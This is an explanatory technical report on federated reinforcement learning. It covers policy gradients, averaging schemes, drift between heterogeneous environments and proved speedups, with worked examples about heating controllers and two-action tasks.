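# Federated reinforcement learning: learning a shared policy without pooling trajectories, and what malicious participants can do to it

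## Reinforcement learning, federated learning and why they were combined

Federated reinforcement learning lets several machines learn one decision-making rule together without sharing their individual experience. It combines two older techniques. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model without handing over their data. Each uses its own data to compute a change to the model, and a central computer combines the changes. The central computer has no access to the experience behind a change, which protects participants' data but also makes it easier for a dishonest participant to submit a false change.

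### Reinforcement learning

An office building's heating controller might read the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time every hour, then set the boiler to off, low or high. In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the agent, and everything it deals with (the building, the weather, the staff) is the environment. The readings make up the state, and the boiler setting is the action. After each action the agent receives a single number called the reward. Here it could be minus the cost of the fuel, minus a penalty if anyone is cold.

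The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) defines it by five things: a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. If the office walls still hold heat from yesterday, the three readings alone don't meet this condition, and the designer should add the wall temperature to the state. The agent usually does not know P in advance and has to act to find out what happens.

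A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, fix those probabilities. Run the policy for a day and the record of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the controller fires the boiler at six in the morning for a reward of −2, then keeps the building warm at seven and eight for a reward of −1 each time. With γ = 0.9, the return is −2 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −3.71. If it leaves the boiler off at six, the first reward is 0, but the staff arrive at a cold building and the next two rewards are −4 and −2, so the return is 0 − 3.6 − 1.62 = −5.22. An agent that considered only the immediate reward would leave the boiler off, even though firing it gives the higher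 return.

The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. If the agent knows the Q-function of the best policy, it can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Some methods therefore learn Q, often with a neural network called a Q-network, and derive the policy from it. Others adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return.

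Either way, learning takes a lot of experience. A new controller acts almost at random, a reward may arrive hours after the action that earned it, and chance events, such as a warm day or an open window, make it harder to link the two. Experience also accumulates slowly in a real building, which goes through only one winter a year.

### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. What people type on a phone is ideal for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes their passwords, so the data stays on the phone. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model a little on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results into a new model.

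The average gives more weight to phones with more data:

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters that phone k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples it has, and n is the total across the phones. A phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as a phone with 100.

If each phone takes one training step and the server averages their models, this gives the same model as averaging the phones' gradients (a gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters) and taking one step at the server. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, lets each phone take many steps before it reports. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two networks gave a bad result when they had started from different random parameters. When both had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of FedAvg starts from a shared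 model, so it meets this second condition. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending one gradient at a time. McMahan and colleagues wanted to reduce communication because they expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less.

They also listed problems that a real system would face but that they set aside, including clients that "send corrupted updates". The plain average gives every update its full weight, whatever it contains.

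### Why join the two

The first reason to combine them is that a single participant often has too little experience to learn from. A controller that learns from several buildings at once gathers experience faster than one that learns from a single building, and *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024) presents this as a way to offset the large amount of data reinforcement learning needs. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a cleaning robot in one house may never meet enough different obstacles to learn to avoid them. Similarly, a hospital that wants to learn a treatment policy has only its own patients to learn from.

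The owners of trajectories often can't or won't pool them. A hospital's trajectories are medical records, and a heating controller's trajectories show when people are home. Even where nobody objects, sending all the trajectories to one place can be impractical. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) lists communication overhead, delay and bottlenecks alongside the privacy risk, and *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026) adds the boundaries between organisations for robot fleets. In federated reinforcement learning, each agent therefore keeps its trajectories and sends an update, either a gradient or a new set of policy parameters. The update can still leak information about the trajectories behind it.

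In the basic federated setting, such as training a phone keyboard model, each phone's dataset exists before training starts, and a bad model in one round leaves it intact. But a reinforcement learning agent that collects fresh experience does so by running the shared policy. If one round produces a bad policy, the honest agents act on it and collect worse experience for the next round.

### The first system, and two kinds of federation

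The idea goes back to *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Feng and colleagues, 2019). Its system has two agents and no averaging server. The agents see different parts of the same world, and only one receives rewards. The paper's example is two hospitals with the same patient, where one holds the cardiogram and the other the electroencephalogram. Each agent feeds its view into its own Q-network, adds random noise to the output to protect its data, and sends the noisy output to the other. A small shared network turns the two outputs into a joint estimate of Q.

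In the main test, two agents had to find each other on a grid full of obstacles. One could see a 3 × 3 area around itself and the other a 5 × 5 area. On the largest grid, 32 × 32, an agent trained only on its own data succeeded in 71.4% of episodes. A Q-network trained on both agents' data, without privacy protection, reached 79.7%. The federated pair reached 77.9% or 82.0%, depending on how Zhuo and colleagues handled the noise during testing.

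Federation appears to give nearly all the benefit of pooling on that measure, but much less on average reward. The average reward was −285.9 for the lone agent, −52.7 with pooled data, and −226.6 or −189.8 for the federated pair, which closes between a quarter and two fifths of the gap. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the cases where federation beat pooling to the structure of their network. If they are right, that structure may also explain some of the gain over the lone agent.

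Two years later, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Federated Reinforcement Learning* and divided it into horizontal and vertical federation. In horizontal federation, the agents face the same kind of task, with the same states and actions, but each has its own environment. The survey's example is self-driving cars, which all brake, accelerate and steer, though no car meets every road and every kind of weather. One car's actions don't affect another car's environment. In vertical federation, the agents have different views of a single environment. The example is a small power grid, where households know their own consumption and the state of their batteries, a solar company knows what its panels generate, and a power company decides when to run the diesel generators.

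The 2019 system that started the field was vertical by this division, which makes it the less common kind. Qi and colleagues mention early horizontal projects, including a player for the video game Pong and a navigation system for robots that share a cloud server. The rest of this report covers the horizontal kind, with N agents and, in most designs, one server. The agents' environments may differ somewhat in how they respond to actions or in what they reward, and these differences are usually called heterogeneity.

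The survey describes the agents in horizontal federation as "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the procedure faithfully but may want to learn one another's private information. Research on attacks drops the assumption that every agent is honest.

### Two neighbouring fields

Parallel reinforcement learning superficially resembles federated reinforcement learning because many copies of an agent act at once and train one policy. But a single owner normally runs all the copies, so the trajectories can be sent wherever they are useful. Most research on distributed reinforcement learning relied on sharing raw experience or on central training, according to *An Overview of Federated Learning at the Edge and Distributed Ledger Technologies* (2021). The largest runs today are of this type. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites Beam, a language model whose four weeks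 of reinforcement learning used more than 100 million trajectories and ran on about 10,500 processors.

Ownership is a better test than message content for telling federated from parallel reinforcement learning, since some parallel methods also send gradients to a central computer. A company that owns every copy of the agent can inspect any trajectory it finds suspicious, and it has little reason to expect its own machines to send false information. The operator of a federated server usually can't inspect trajectories. Qi and colleagues add that parallel methods generally assume identical environments for all copies, which separate buildings or hospitals will not provide.

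Multi-agent reinforcement learning usually deals with agents that share an environment, such as cars at one junction or players in one game. Each agent's actions affect what the others experience, so the environment seems to change as the other agents learn. In horizontal federation, each agent acts in its own environment, so a heating controller in Oslo does not affect the temperature in Lisbon. The agents influence one another only through the updates they exchange via the server, so a malicious agent can harm the others only through those updates.

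Researchers do not always use the terms this way. Cheruiyot and colleagues treat federated reinforcement learning as one branch of the multi-agent field, alongside one where agents pass parameters to their neighbours without a server and another where agents compete.

### What is in use

Federated learning on its own is well established. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google uses it for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and smart replies, Apple uses it for keyboard suggestions and Siri's speech recognition, and groups of hospitals or banks have built federated systems for medical records and fraud detection. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that FedAvg and its variants were among the most popular algorithms in practice.

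Google has since moved away from the original design. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing gradients, and secure hardware at the server decrypts the data only for programs that Google has published in advance. For a Japanese keyboard model, the old system used 8.5 million devices over 38 days of training, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. A phone could presumably still upload false data, but it no longer sends a gradient that it could forge.

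Ordinary reinforcement learning is also used in industry. Meta uses it to control the cooling of its data centres and credits it with saving energy and water (*Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024).

The combination is at a much earlier stage. The heating study describes a real network of controllers only hypothetically. Agarwal, McMahan and Xu (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Federated Contextual Bandit Algorithms*, tested a simpler relative, in which decisions have no effect on later states, in simulations built from public datasets. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Federated Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose the method for agents built on language models and provide a test environment for it. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes a laboratory demonstration on a real robot. Twenty clients trained for 100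 rounds on data recorded in the real world, and the resulting policy steered a small two-wheeled TurtleBot around an obstacle to its target, which the competing methods failed to do.

The nearest thing to a commercial deployment comes from OctaiPipe, a British company that sells software for cooling data centres. Its user guide, *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, explains how to train a policy across several devices, and the sample settings (gravity, the mass of a cart) look like those of a textbook pole-balancing exercise. When ABB announced a minority stake in the company in December 2025, it described the cooling product as using "federated AI, multi-agent reinforcement learning" and digital twins (software copies of a plant).

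Italtel's *AI in data centres* (2026) reports that the product is live at a two-megawatt data centre in Italy and cuts the energy cost of cooling by up to 30%. But the announcement mentions only a digital twin and "collaborative AI agents" at that one site. None of the three documents describes a policy that separate sites trained together.

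## One training round, step by step

At the start of a round, the server sends the current policy parameters, θ, to all the agents or to a random selection of them. Each agent runs the policy in its own environment to collect a batch of B trajectories, uses them to compute an update to θ, and sends that update to the server. The server averages the updates and applies the result to θ, which is then used in the next round. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, trained 30 agents this way. On a pole-balancing task, each agent ran 16 trajectories a round and 5,000 in all, or about 310 rounds. On a simulated moon landing, each ran 64 a round and 10,000 in all, or about 160 rounds. This description assumes for now that every agent is honest.

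### The objective and the gradient

An average of updates is useful only if the agents are all trying to raise the same quantity. The usual choice is the mean of their expected returns:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ(θ), where Jᵢ(θ) = E[G(τ)]

Here N is the number of agents, and τ is a trajectory that agent i produces by running the policy in its own environment. G(τ) is the return of that trajectory, and E is the average over all the trajectories that chance could produce. Fang and colleagues use a sum instead of a mean, which doesn't change which policy is best. Unequal weights can change it, and *FedKL* (Xie and Song, 2022) weights each agent by the amount of data it has, as FedAvg does. Even an unweighted mean can favor a policy that serves one agent badly. For example, a policy that gives nine buildings a return of 10 and the tenth a return of 0 has a higher mean than a policy that gives all ten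 a return of 8.

An agent doesn't know the transition probabilities of its environment, so it can't calculate the gradient of Jᵢ. It can estimate the gradient from its trajectories with REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992:

gᵢ = (1/B) Σₖ [Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)] × [Gₖ − b]

The index k runs over the B trajectories and t over the steps within each one, and aₜ and sₜ are the action and state at step t. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) makes that action more likely in that state. Gₖ is the return of trajectory k, and b is a constant baseline. If Gₖ is above b, the formula makes all the trajectory's actions more likely, including any bad ones, and if Gₖ is below b, it makes them all less likely.

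The logarithm corrects for how often the policy chooses each action. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, a rare action counts for more each time it occurs, which makes up for its occurring less often. The logarithm also removes the environment's transition probabilities from the gradient. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the transition terms have zero gradient because they don't contain θ.

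The server then takes a step of size η along the average:

θ ← θ + η (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ

### Three agents, two actions

Take a task with one state, two actions and one action per trajectory. Action A has reward 1 and action B has reward 0. The policy is a softmax, which turns two parameters into probabilities:

π(A) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Both parameters start at 0, so the policy is 50/50. For a softmax, the derivative of log π(A) with respect to θ_A is 1 − π(A), which is 0.5 here. With b = 0, each draw of A therefore contributes 0.5 to the gradient for θ_A, and each draw of B contributes nothing because its reward is 0. Three agents draw four actions each:

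| Agent | Draws | Gradient for θ_A | Probability of A if the agent took the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AABA | 0.375 | 0.68 |
| 2 | ABBB | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| 3 | AABB | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The mean gradient for θ_A is 0.25. It equals the exact gradient, π(A) × (1 − π(A)), only because exactly six of the twelve draws happened to be A. The gradient for θ_B is −0.25, so a step of size 1 moves θ_A to 0.25 and θ_B to −0.25, which raises the probability of A to about 0.62.

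The first agent's gradient is three times the second's, although both ran the same policy in the same environment and reported honestly. A baseline of 0.5 would remove the spread. A draw of A would then contribute 0.5 × 0.5 and a draw of B (−0.5) × (−0.5), so every draw would give 0.25 and all three agents would report the exact gradient. In real tasks the noise doesn't cancel completely, but a good baseline still removes much of it.

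### What the agents send

In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021), agents send gradients and the server takes the step. In other designs, each agent takes the step and sends its new parameters. As with FedAvg, the two designs give the same result if each agent takes a single step. In the example, averaging the three agents' new parameters also gives 0.25 and −0.25.

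Some methods send more than a gradient. Natural policy gradient also uses information about how the policy's behaviour curves as its parameters change, which can require sending a matrix with d² entries for a policy with d parameters. For a small network of 10,000 parameters, that is 100 million numbers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes an approximation that reduces the message to the order of d. In *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Liang, Zhang and Xue, 2026), agents send compressed summary statistics only when a measure of how much they have learned since the last exchange crosses a threshold. Communication then grows with the logarithm of the amount of experience. The paper's guarantee covers only problems in which the quantities to learn are linear in known features.

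### One local step or many

If training takes 1,000 gradient steps, the server has to exchange messages with every agent 1,000 times at one step per round, but only 100 times at ten steps per round. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, consider the one-step version "quite impractical" because of its communication load. Usually, each agent instead takes H steps before it reports, as in FedAvg.

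Local steps reduce the number of messages, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of trajectories, because an agent normally collects new ones for each step. In the algorithm from *Momentum-Based Federated Reinforcement Learning with Interaction and Communication Efficiency* (Yue, Hua and colleagues, 2024), an agent that takes more local steps can use fewer trajectories for each.

The price is drift. Between exchanges, each agent climbs towards what is best in its own environment, and the average of several good local policies needn't be a good shared policy. Change the two-action example so that the first agent gets 1 for A and nothing for B, while a second agent gets 0.6 for B and nothing for A. Always choosing A gives the pair a mean return of 0.5, and always choosing B gives 0.3, so the best shared policy is to choose A. Let both agents compute exact gradients and take steps of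 size 1:

- If they average after every step, the probability of A is 0.72 after ten steps.
- If they average once, after ten local steps, the first agent has reached 0.94 and the second 0.11. Averaging their parameters gives 0.58.

The second schedule used a tenth of the messages and made less than half the progress. An agent's gradient shrinks as its policy becomes nearly deterministic, so the first agent's stronger preference barely affects the average by the end.

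Identical environments don't prevent drift entirely. After one step from different random draws, the three agents in the table would choose A with probabilities of 0.68, 0.56 and 0.62. Each would collect its next batch under its own new policy, so their data would also start to differ.

How many local steps are too many depends on the step size and on how different the environments are. For averaged policies, Jin and colleagues derived an error bound in which some terms fall with the number of local steps and others rise, so the best number is in between. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025) later studied policies that store a separate parameter for every state and action, in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*. They proved that, with many local steps, the shared policy can approach the average return the agents would get if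 each had its own best policy, except for a gap that grows with the differences between environments and disappears if there are none. Their drift term contains a factor of H − 1, so it is zero when the agents average after every step.

To keep the agents' policies close, FedKL subtracts a penalty from each agent's local objective for moving away from the shared policy. The penalty is based on the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, which is a more direct measure than comparing parameters because two networks with quite different parameters can still act alike. Xie and Song proved that local training can improve the shared objective if the penalty is strong enough. In their experiments, FedKL learned faster and more steadily than FedAvg, and the penalty allowed larger steps. In Yue and colleagues' method, the agents send the direction of their latest step along with their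 parameters. The server averages both, takes an extra step along the average direction, and gives every agent that direction to continue from.

### Averaging policies or Q-functions

Jin and colleagues compared two averaging methods, QAvg and PAvg. In QAvg, each agent updates its own table of Q-values several times and sends it to the server, which averages the tables entry by entry. In PAvg, the agents send tables of action probabilities instead. With one local update per round, QAvg's averaged table changes exactly as if a single agent were learning in an imaginary environment whose transition probabilities are the mean of those in the agents' environments. Any fixed number of local updates per round eventually leads to the same table. This guarantee no longer holds if the agents never communicate during training and the server averages only their finished tables. Theorists still have agents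 combine their Q-estimates on a schedule, as in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026).

An agent that follows a Q-function always takes the same action in the same state. This doesn't hurt a single agent, because some deterministic policy is always optimal for it. Labbi and colleagues proved that a group of agents with different environments can do much worse when their shared policy is deterministic. Their experiments included environments of two types, where the actions that take one type of agent to a permanently rewarding state leave the other type in the same state.

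A simplified version has one starting state, two actions (left and right), and a discount factor of 0.95. Left takes the first agent to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and right does the same for the second agent. Always going left gives the first agent a return of 19 and the second agent 0, for a mean of 9.5. Choosing at random soon gets both agents to a rewarding state and gives each a return of about 18.1. A policy with memory, which goes left once and then right if that failed, raises the mean slightly, to 18.5. Labbi and colleagues consider policies with memory too complex for practice and choose random ones, which a softmax can represent but a rule that always picks the highest-Q action can't.

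### Whether to share the critic

Many systems also train a critic, a second network that estimates expected returns. The agent uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic serves as the baseline b, but with a separate value for each state. The server can average the critics too, or each agent can keep its own. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), on robots that learn to navigate different layouts, averages only the policies.

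If the agents do share critics, the order in which each agent trains its policy and critic matters. *The Actor-Critic Update Order Matters for PPO in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Song, 2025) studies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far the policy moves in one update. Agents normally train the critic first and then use it to train the policy. In a federation, each agent therefore improves its policy with a critic it has just fitted to its own environment, and the policies move apart. Xie and Song instead have each agent train its policy first, using the averaged critic from the previous round so that all agents work from the same estimates, and then update the critic.

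Agents trained with FedRAC earned higher rewards and learned faster in five experiments, including a traffic simulation in which conditions differed greatly between cars. FedRAC depends heavily on an accurate critic. The agents could also average the critics first and the policies afterwards, but this takes two exchanges per round.

Language models often learn without a critic. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the model write several responses to one prompt and scores each against the others. *PubSwap* (2026) gives the formula:

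A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the reward of one response, r̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Dividing by σ causes a problem in a federation because it hides how much the rewards differ. If one agent's two responses earn 0 and 1, and another agent's earn 0.50 and 0.52, both pairs become −1 and +1, so a gain of 0.02 looks as large as a gain of 1. *FGRPO* (2026) warns that plain averaging of such updates can be unreliable for this reason. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to agents whose rewards have a larger standard deviation, which would favour the first agent in this example. On mathematical reasoning tasks, it clearly beat FedAvg and came close to central training, and it cut communication by a factor of 32 without loss.

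### Learning from data the policy produced

Fan and colleagues give three reasons why methods from federated supervised learning don't carry over directly. The first is that the data depend on the shared policy, unlike the text stored on a phone. This can stall training. Suppose a bad update in the original two-action example has pushed the probability of A down to 1%. Three agents with four draws each will see no A in 89% of rounds. With b = 0, their gradients in those rounds are all zero, so the policy stays as bad as it was. Adding agents would help only by increasing the number of draws, since they all run the same bad policy.

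Noise is the second reason. Yue and colleagues point out that the randomness in a trajectory compounds with its length, so gradient estimates for long tasks vary a great deal. According to Fan and colleagues, plain policy gradient needs about 1/ε² trajectories, where ε is the squared length of the final gradient. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many trajectories. Their own method needs about 1/ε^(5/3), or 46 times as many for the same improvement. Averaging over agents also reduces the noise, which is the source of the proved speedups from federation. But noise also makes honest agents' updates differ, so any robust aggregation rule has more difficulty telling a false update from an honest one.

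The third reason is that the objective can have many local optima, which are policies that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Neural networks in supervised learning have this problem too. For a single agent with a softmax table, the gradient provably becomes small only near the best policy or where the policy gives the best actions almost no probability. Labbi and colleagues constructed a case in which averaging over different environments destroys this property, even though each agent's own objective has it. Many proofs, including Fan and colleagues', therefore establish only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may be a poor local optimum.

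### Correcting for an older policy

REINFORCE assumes that the trajectories come from the policy it is improving. This assumption fails whenever the policy has changed since the agent collected them. In GRPO, for instance, training may take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and from the second step on, the batch comes from an older policy.

A gradient can also be out of date when the server doesn't wait for every agent. In *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates* (Lan, Han and colleagues, 2024), the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives. If two agents need one minute to compute a gradient and a third needs ten, a server that waits for all three gets three gradients every ten minutes, while one that doesn't wait gets 21. But by the time the slow agent's gradient arrives, the other two agents have changed the policy up to 20 times.

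Importance weighting corrects for the mismatch. The agent multiplies each trajectory's contribution by how much more likely the trajectory is under the new policy than under the old one:

w(τ) = Πₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the agent needs only the two policies to compute w.

In the three-agent example, the new policy chooses A with probability 0.62, and the exact gradient is 0.235. If an agent estimates this gradient from draws made under the old 50/50 policy without weighting them, it will get 0.19 on average, because those draws contain too few As. Weighting each A by 0.62/0.5, or about 1.24, brings the average back to 0.235.

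Fan and colleagues and Yue and colleagues use the same correction in the other direction to reduce noise. They take fresh trajectories from the current policy and use them to compute two gradients, one for the current policy and a weighted one for an earlier policy. Because the gradients share trajectories, subtracting one from the other cancels much of their noise. The difference is a fairly precise estimate of how the gradient has changed, and the algorithm can add it to an earlier gradient estimate instead of starting from scratch.

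The weights become unreliable when the policies are far apart or the trajectories are long. If each of 100 actions is 5% more likely under the new policy, the weight is about 131, and if each is 5% less likely, it is 0.006. A few trajectories can then dominate a batch, and the correction adds more noise than it removes. Both proofs assume that the variance of the weights stays below some constant.

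Lan and colleagues handle late gradients without weighting them. They have agents collect trajectories with a policy slightly past the latest one, in the direction of the last parameter update. They chose the distance so that the main error terms from sampling under a changing policy cancel in the proof.

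## What honest agents gain by training together

Federation mainly helps by making the gradient estimate less noisy. In the two-action task, an agent that draws four actions estimates the gradient for θ_A correctly on average, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.125, half the size of the gradient. Averaging the estimates from three such agents reduces the standard deviation to 0.072.

### When less noise means faster learning

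If N estimates are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

Var((1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ) = σ²/N

The standard deviation falls only by a factor of √N, so it takes 100 agents to make the noise ten times smaller. Correlation between agents weakens the effect. If ten buildings share a city's weather and every pair of gradients has a correlation of 0.1, averaging cuts the variance by a factor of 5.3 instead of 10. At that correlation, even unlimited agents can't cut it by more than a factor of 10.

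Lower variance becomes a linear speedup if the agents can use it to take larger steps. Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Stochastic Approximation under Markov Noise and Heterogeneity*, start from a standard bound for a single agent that takes T steps of size α:

expected squared error ≤ C₁(1 − C₀α)ᵀ + C₂α

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second is noise. Averaging over N agents divides the noise term by N, so the agents can take steps N times as large and need about 1/N as many.

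For example, suppose all three constants are 1 and the target error is 0.01, half from each term. One agent needs a step size of 0.005 and takes about 1,060 steps. Ten agents can use a step size of 0.05 and take about 100 steps. But every algorithm has a largest safe step size. If it is 0.1 here, 20 agents reach it and finish in about 50 steps, and 200 agents would still need about 50.

### Proofs for correlated experience

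Samples from one trajectory are not independent. An office at 19 degrees at nine o'clock will probably be near 19 degrees at ten, so a hundred consecutive readings contain less information than a hundred from random days. Khodadadian and colleagues were the first to prove a linear speedup for federated agents that learn from such samples and take several local steps between exchanges. They assume that the agents' trajectories are independent of one another and that each environment's dependence on its starting state fades exponentially. For Q-learning, every agent must also keep visiting every pair of state and action. With H local steps per round, their bound on the largest squared error in the Q-table is:

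C₁cᵀ/α + C₂ατ²/N + C₃(H − 1)α²τ

Here c is slightly below 1, and τ, which grows with log(1/α), reflects how long the correlation lasts. The last term is the error caused by drift. Adding agents doesn't reduce it, but it contains α², so a small step size makes it much smaller than the noise term. The agents can therefore take T/N local steps per round and need only N rounds in the whole run.

The proof shows how the error depends on N, but the other constants in its bound are huge. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* (Woo, Joshi and Chi, 2023) compares this bound with the best one for a single agent. The federated bound is lower only if N exceeds roughly |S|⁶|A|⁴/(1 − γ)⁵, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, that is more than a trillion agents. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so real federations may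 do far better.

Woo and colleagues proved a much tighter bound. They also showed that each agent doesn't have to visit every state-action pair, as long as the agents together cover them all. For example, one controller can learn about cold mornings and another about warm ones.

Equal averaging wastes some of this benefit. If only one agent of 20 has tried an action in a given state, the average mixes its new estimate with 19 old ones. Woo and colleagues weight each agent's estimate by (1 − η)^(−n), where η is the learning rate and n is how often the agent has visited that state-action pair since the last exchange. With η = 0.05 and 25 visits, the agent that tried the action in this example gets a weight of about 16% instead of 5%. The method relies on the counts agents report, so an agent can gain influence by exaggerating them.

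The experiment compared the two rules on a task with two states and 20 actions, in which each of 20 agents only ever took one action. Both rules found the right Q-function, but the weighted one found it much faster. Its error was lowest with about 50 local steps per round, while equal averaging got worse as the number of local steps grew. As the number of agents increased from 20 to 100, accuracy rose under both rules, and more steeply under weighting.

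For policy gradients, Labbi and colleagues proved a linear speedup when the target error ε is larger than the gap caused by differences between the agents' environments. Each of the N agents then needs about 1/(Nε³) samples. Adding a bonus for keeping the policy random reduces this to about 1/(Nε), ignoring logarithmic factors, but the agents then optimise return plus the bonus instead of return alone.

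### How much communication a speedup needs

Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, proved that agents need at least 1/(1 − γ) rounds of communication to get any speedup, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 10 rounds for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Their algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, achieves this minimum for any number of agents and also uses as few samples as any algorithm can, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

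Both results assume that every agent has a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. A heating controller that learns from a real building doesn't have this, because in July it can't observe how the building would respond on a freezing morning.

An agent that learns in the real world also loses return through its mistakes. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total shortfall compared with always following the best policy. In Liang and colleagues' algorithm, the combined regret of N agents grows with √(NT) when each collects T trajectories. Each agent's share is therefore proportional to 1/√N, so each of four agents loses half as much as it would alone. The guarantee still holds if the agents' environments differ slightly, up to a limit of about √(d/(NT)) for d features. With ten features, ten agents and 10,000 trajectories each, that limit is 0.01, and it shrinks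 as the run gets longer.

Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) proved in *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-Learning* that regret can grow with log T instead of √T, where T is the number of steps, if the best action in each state beats the others by a clear margin. Going from 10,000 to a million steps multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes simulations with ten agents in which regret and the number of rounds both appeared to grow logarithmically. The larger of the two test problems had ten states and five actions, and each run took two million episodes.

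### Learning curves with one, three and ten agents

Fan and colleagues tested the benefit of federation with neural-network policies. Their guarantee is weaker than a linear speedup, since each of N honest agents needs 1/N^(2/3) as many trajectories as a lone agent. That is about half as many with three agents and 22% as many with ten. Ten agents together therefore collect about 2.2 times as many trajectories as one agent training alone.

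The experiments used one, three and ten honest agents on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (a simulated moon landing) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged robot that learns to run). The score after every round was the mean return of the server's policy over ten test trajectories. Each experiment ran with ten random seeds, and all the algorithms used the same seeds and starting policies.

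On all three tasks, three agents did significantly better than one, and ten did even better. With one agent, the method performed about as well as SVRPG, an earlier single-agent algorithm that also reduces noise by reusing old gradients. The improvement with three and ten agents therefore comes from federation, not from a better single-agent method.

All the agents used identical copies of the simulator, as the theory assumes. The server also had a copy, which it used to sample small batches of trajectories between exchanges. The operator of a federation of hospitals would not have such a copy.

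### When the environments differ

Suppose a heating controller can start the boiler early, late or in between. One building has thick stone walls and the other has light ones:

| Start | Return, stone building | Return, light building | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| In between | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Late | −20 | 10 | −5 |

The two controllers receive the same readings, so a shared policy can't tell the buildings apart. The best shared policy always starts in between and gets a return of 2 in each building. Either controller could get 10 on its own, so both would be better off leaving the federation once they have enough experience.

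Averaging may not even produce the compromise. Suppose both controllers begin with equal probabilities and take 100 exact gradient steps of size 1. If they average after every step, the shared policy starts in between more than 99% of the time. If they average only once, at the end, it does so 13% of the time, because each controller has learned to avoid the compromise in favor of a better option. The mean return is then −4.1, which is worse than the −2.7 from choosing at random.

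FedKL's penalty on moving away from the shared policy addresses this second problem, but it can't raise the return of the compromise above 2.

QAvg has a different weakness. The imaginary average environment it learns in may resemble none of the real ones. For example, a robot may have to go from the hall through a corridor to the kitchen. In one house the corridor door is open and the kitchen door is locked, and in the other it is the other way round, so the robot can't reach the kitchen in either. In the imaginary house, each door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying always reaches the kitchen eventually.

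Jin and colleagues bounded the error this can cause. As Xie and Song (2025) restate the result in *Client Selection for Federated Policy Optimization with Environment Heterogeneity*, a policy's value in the imaginary environment differs from its mean value in the real ones by at most:

γRκ/(1 − γ)²

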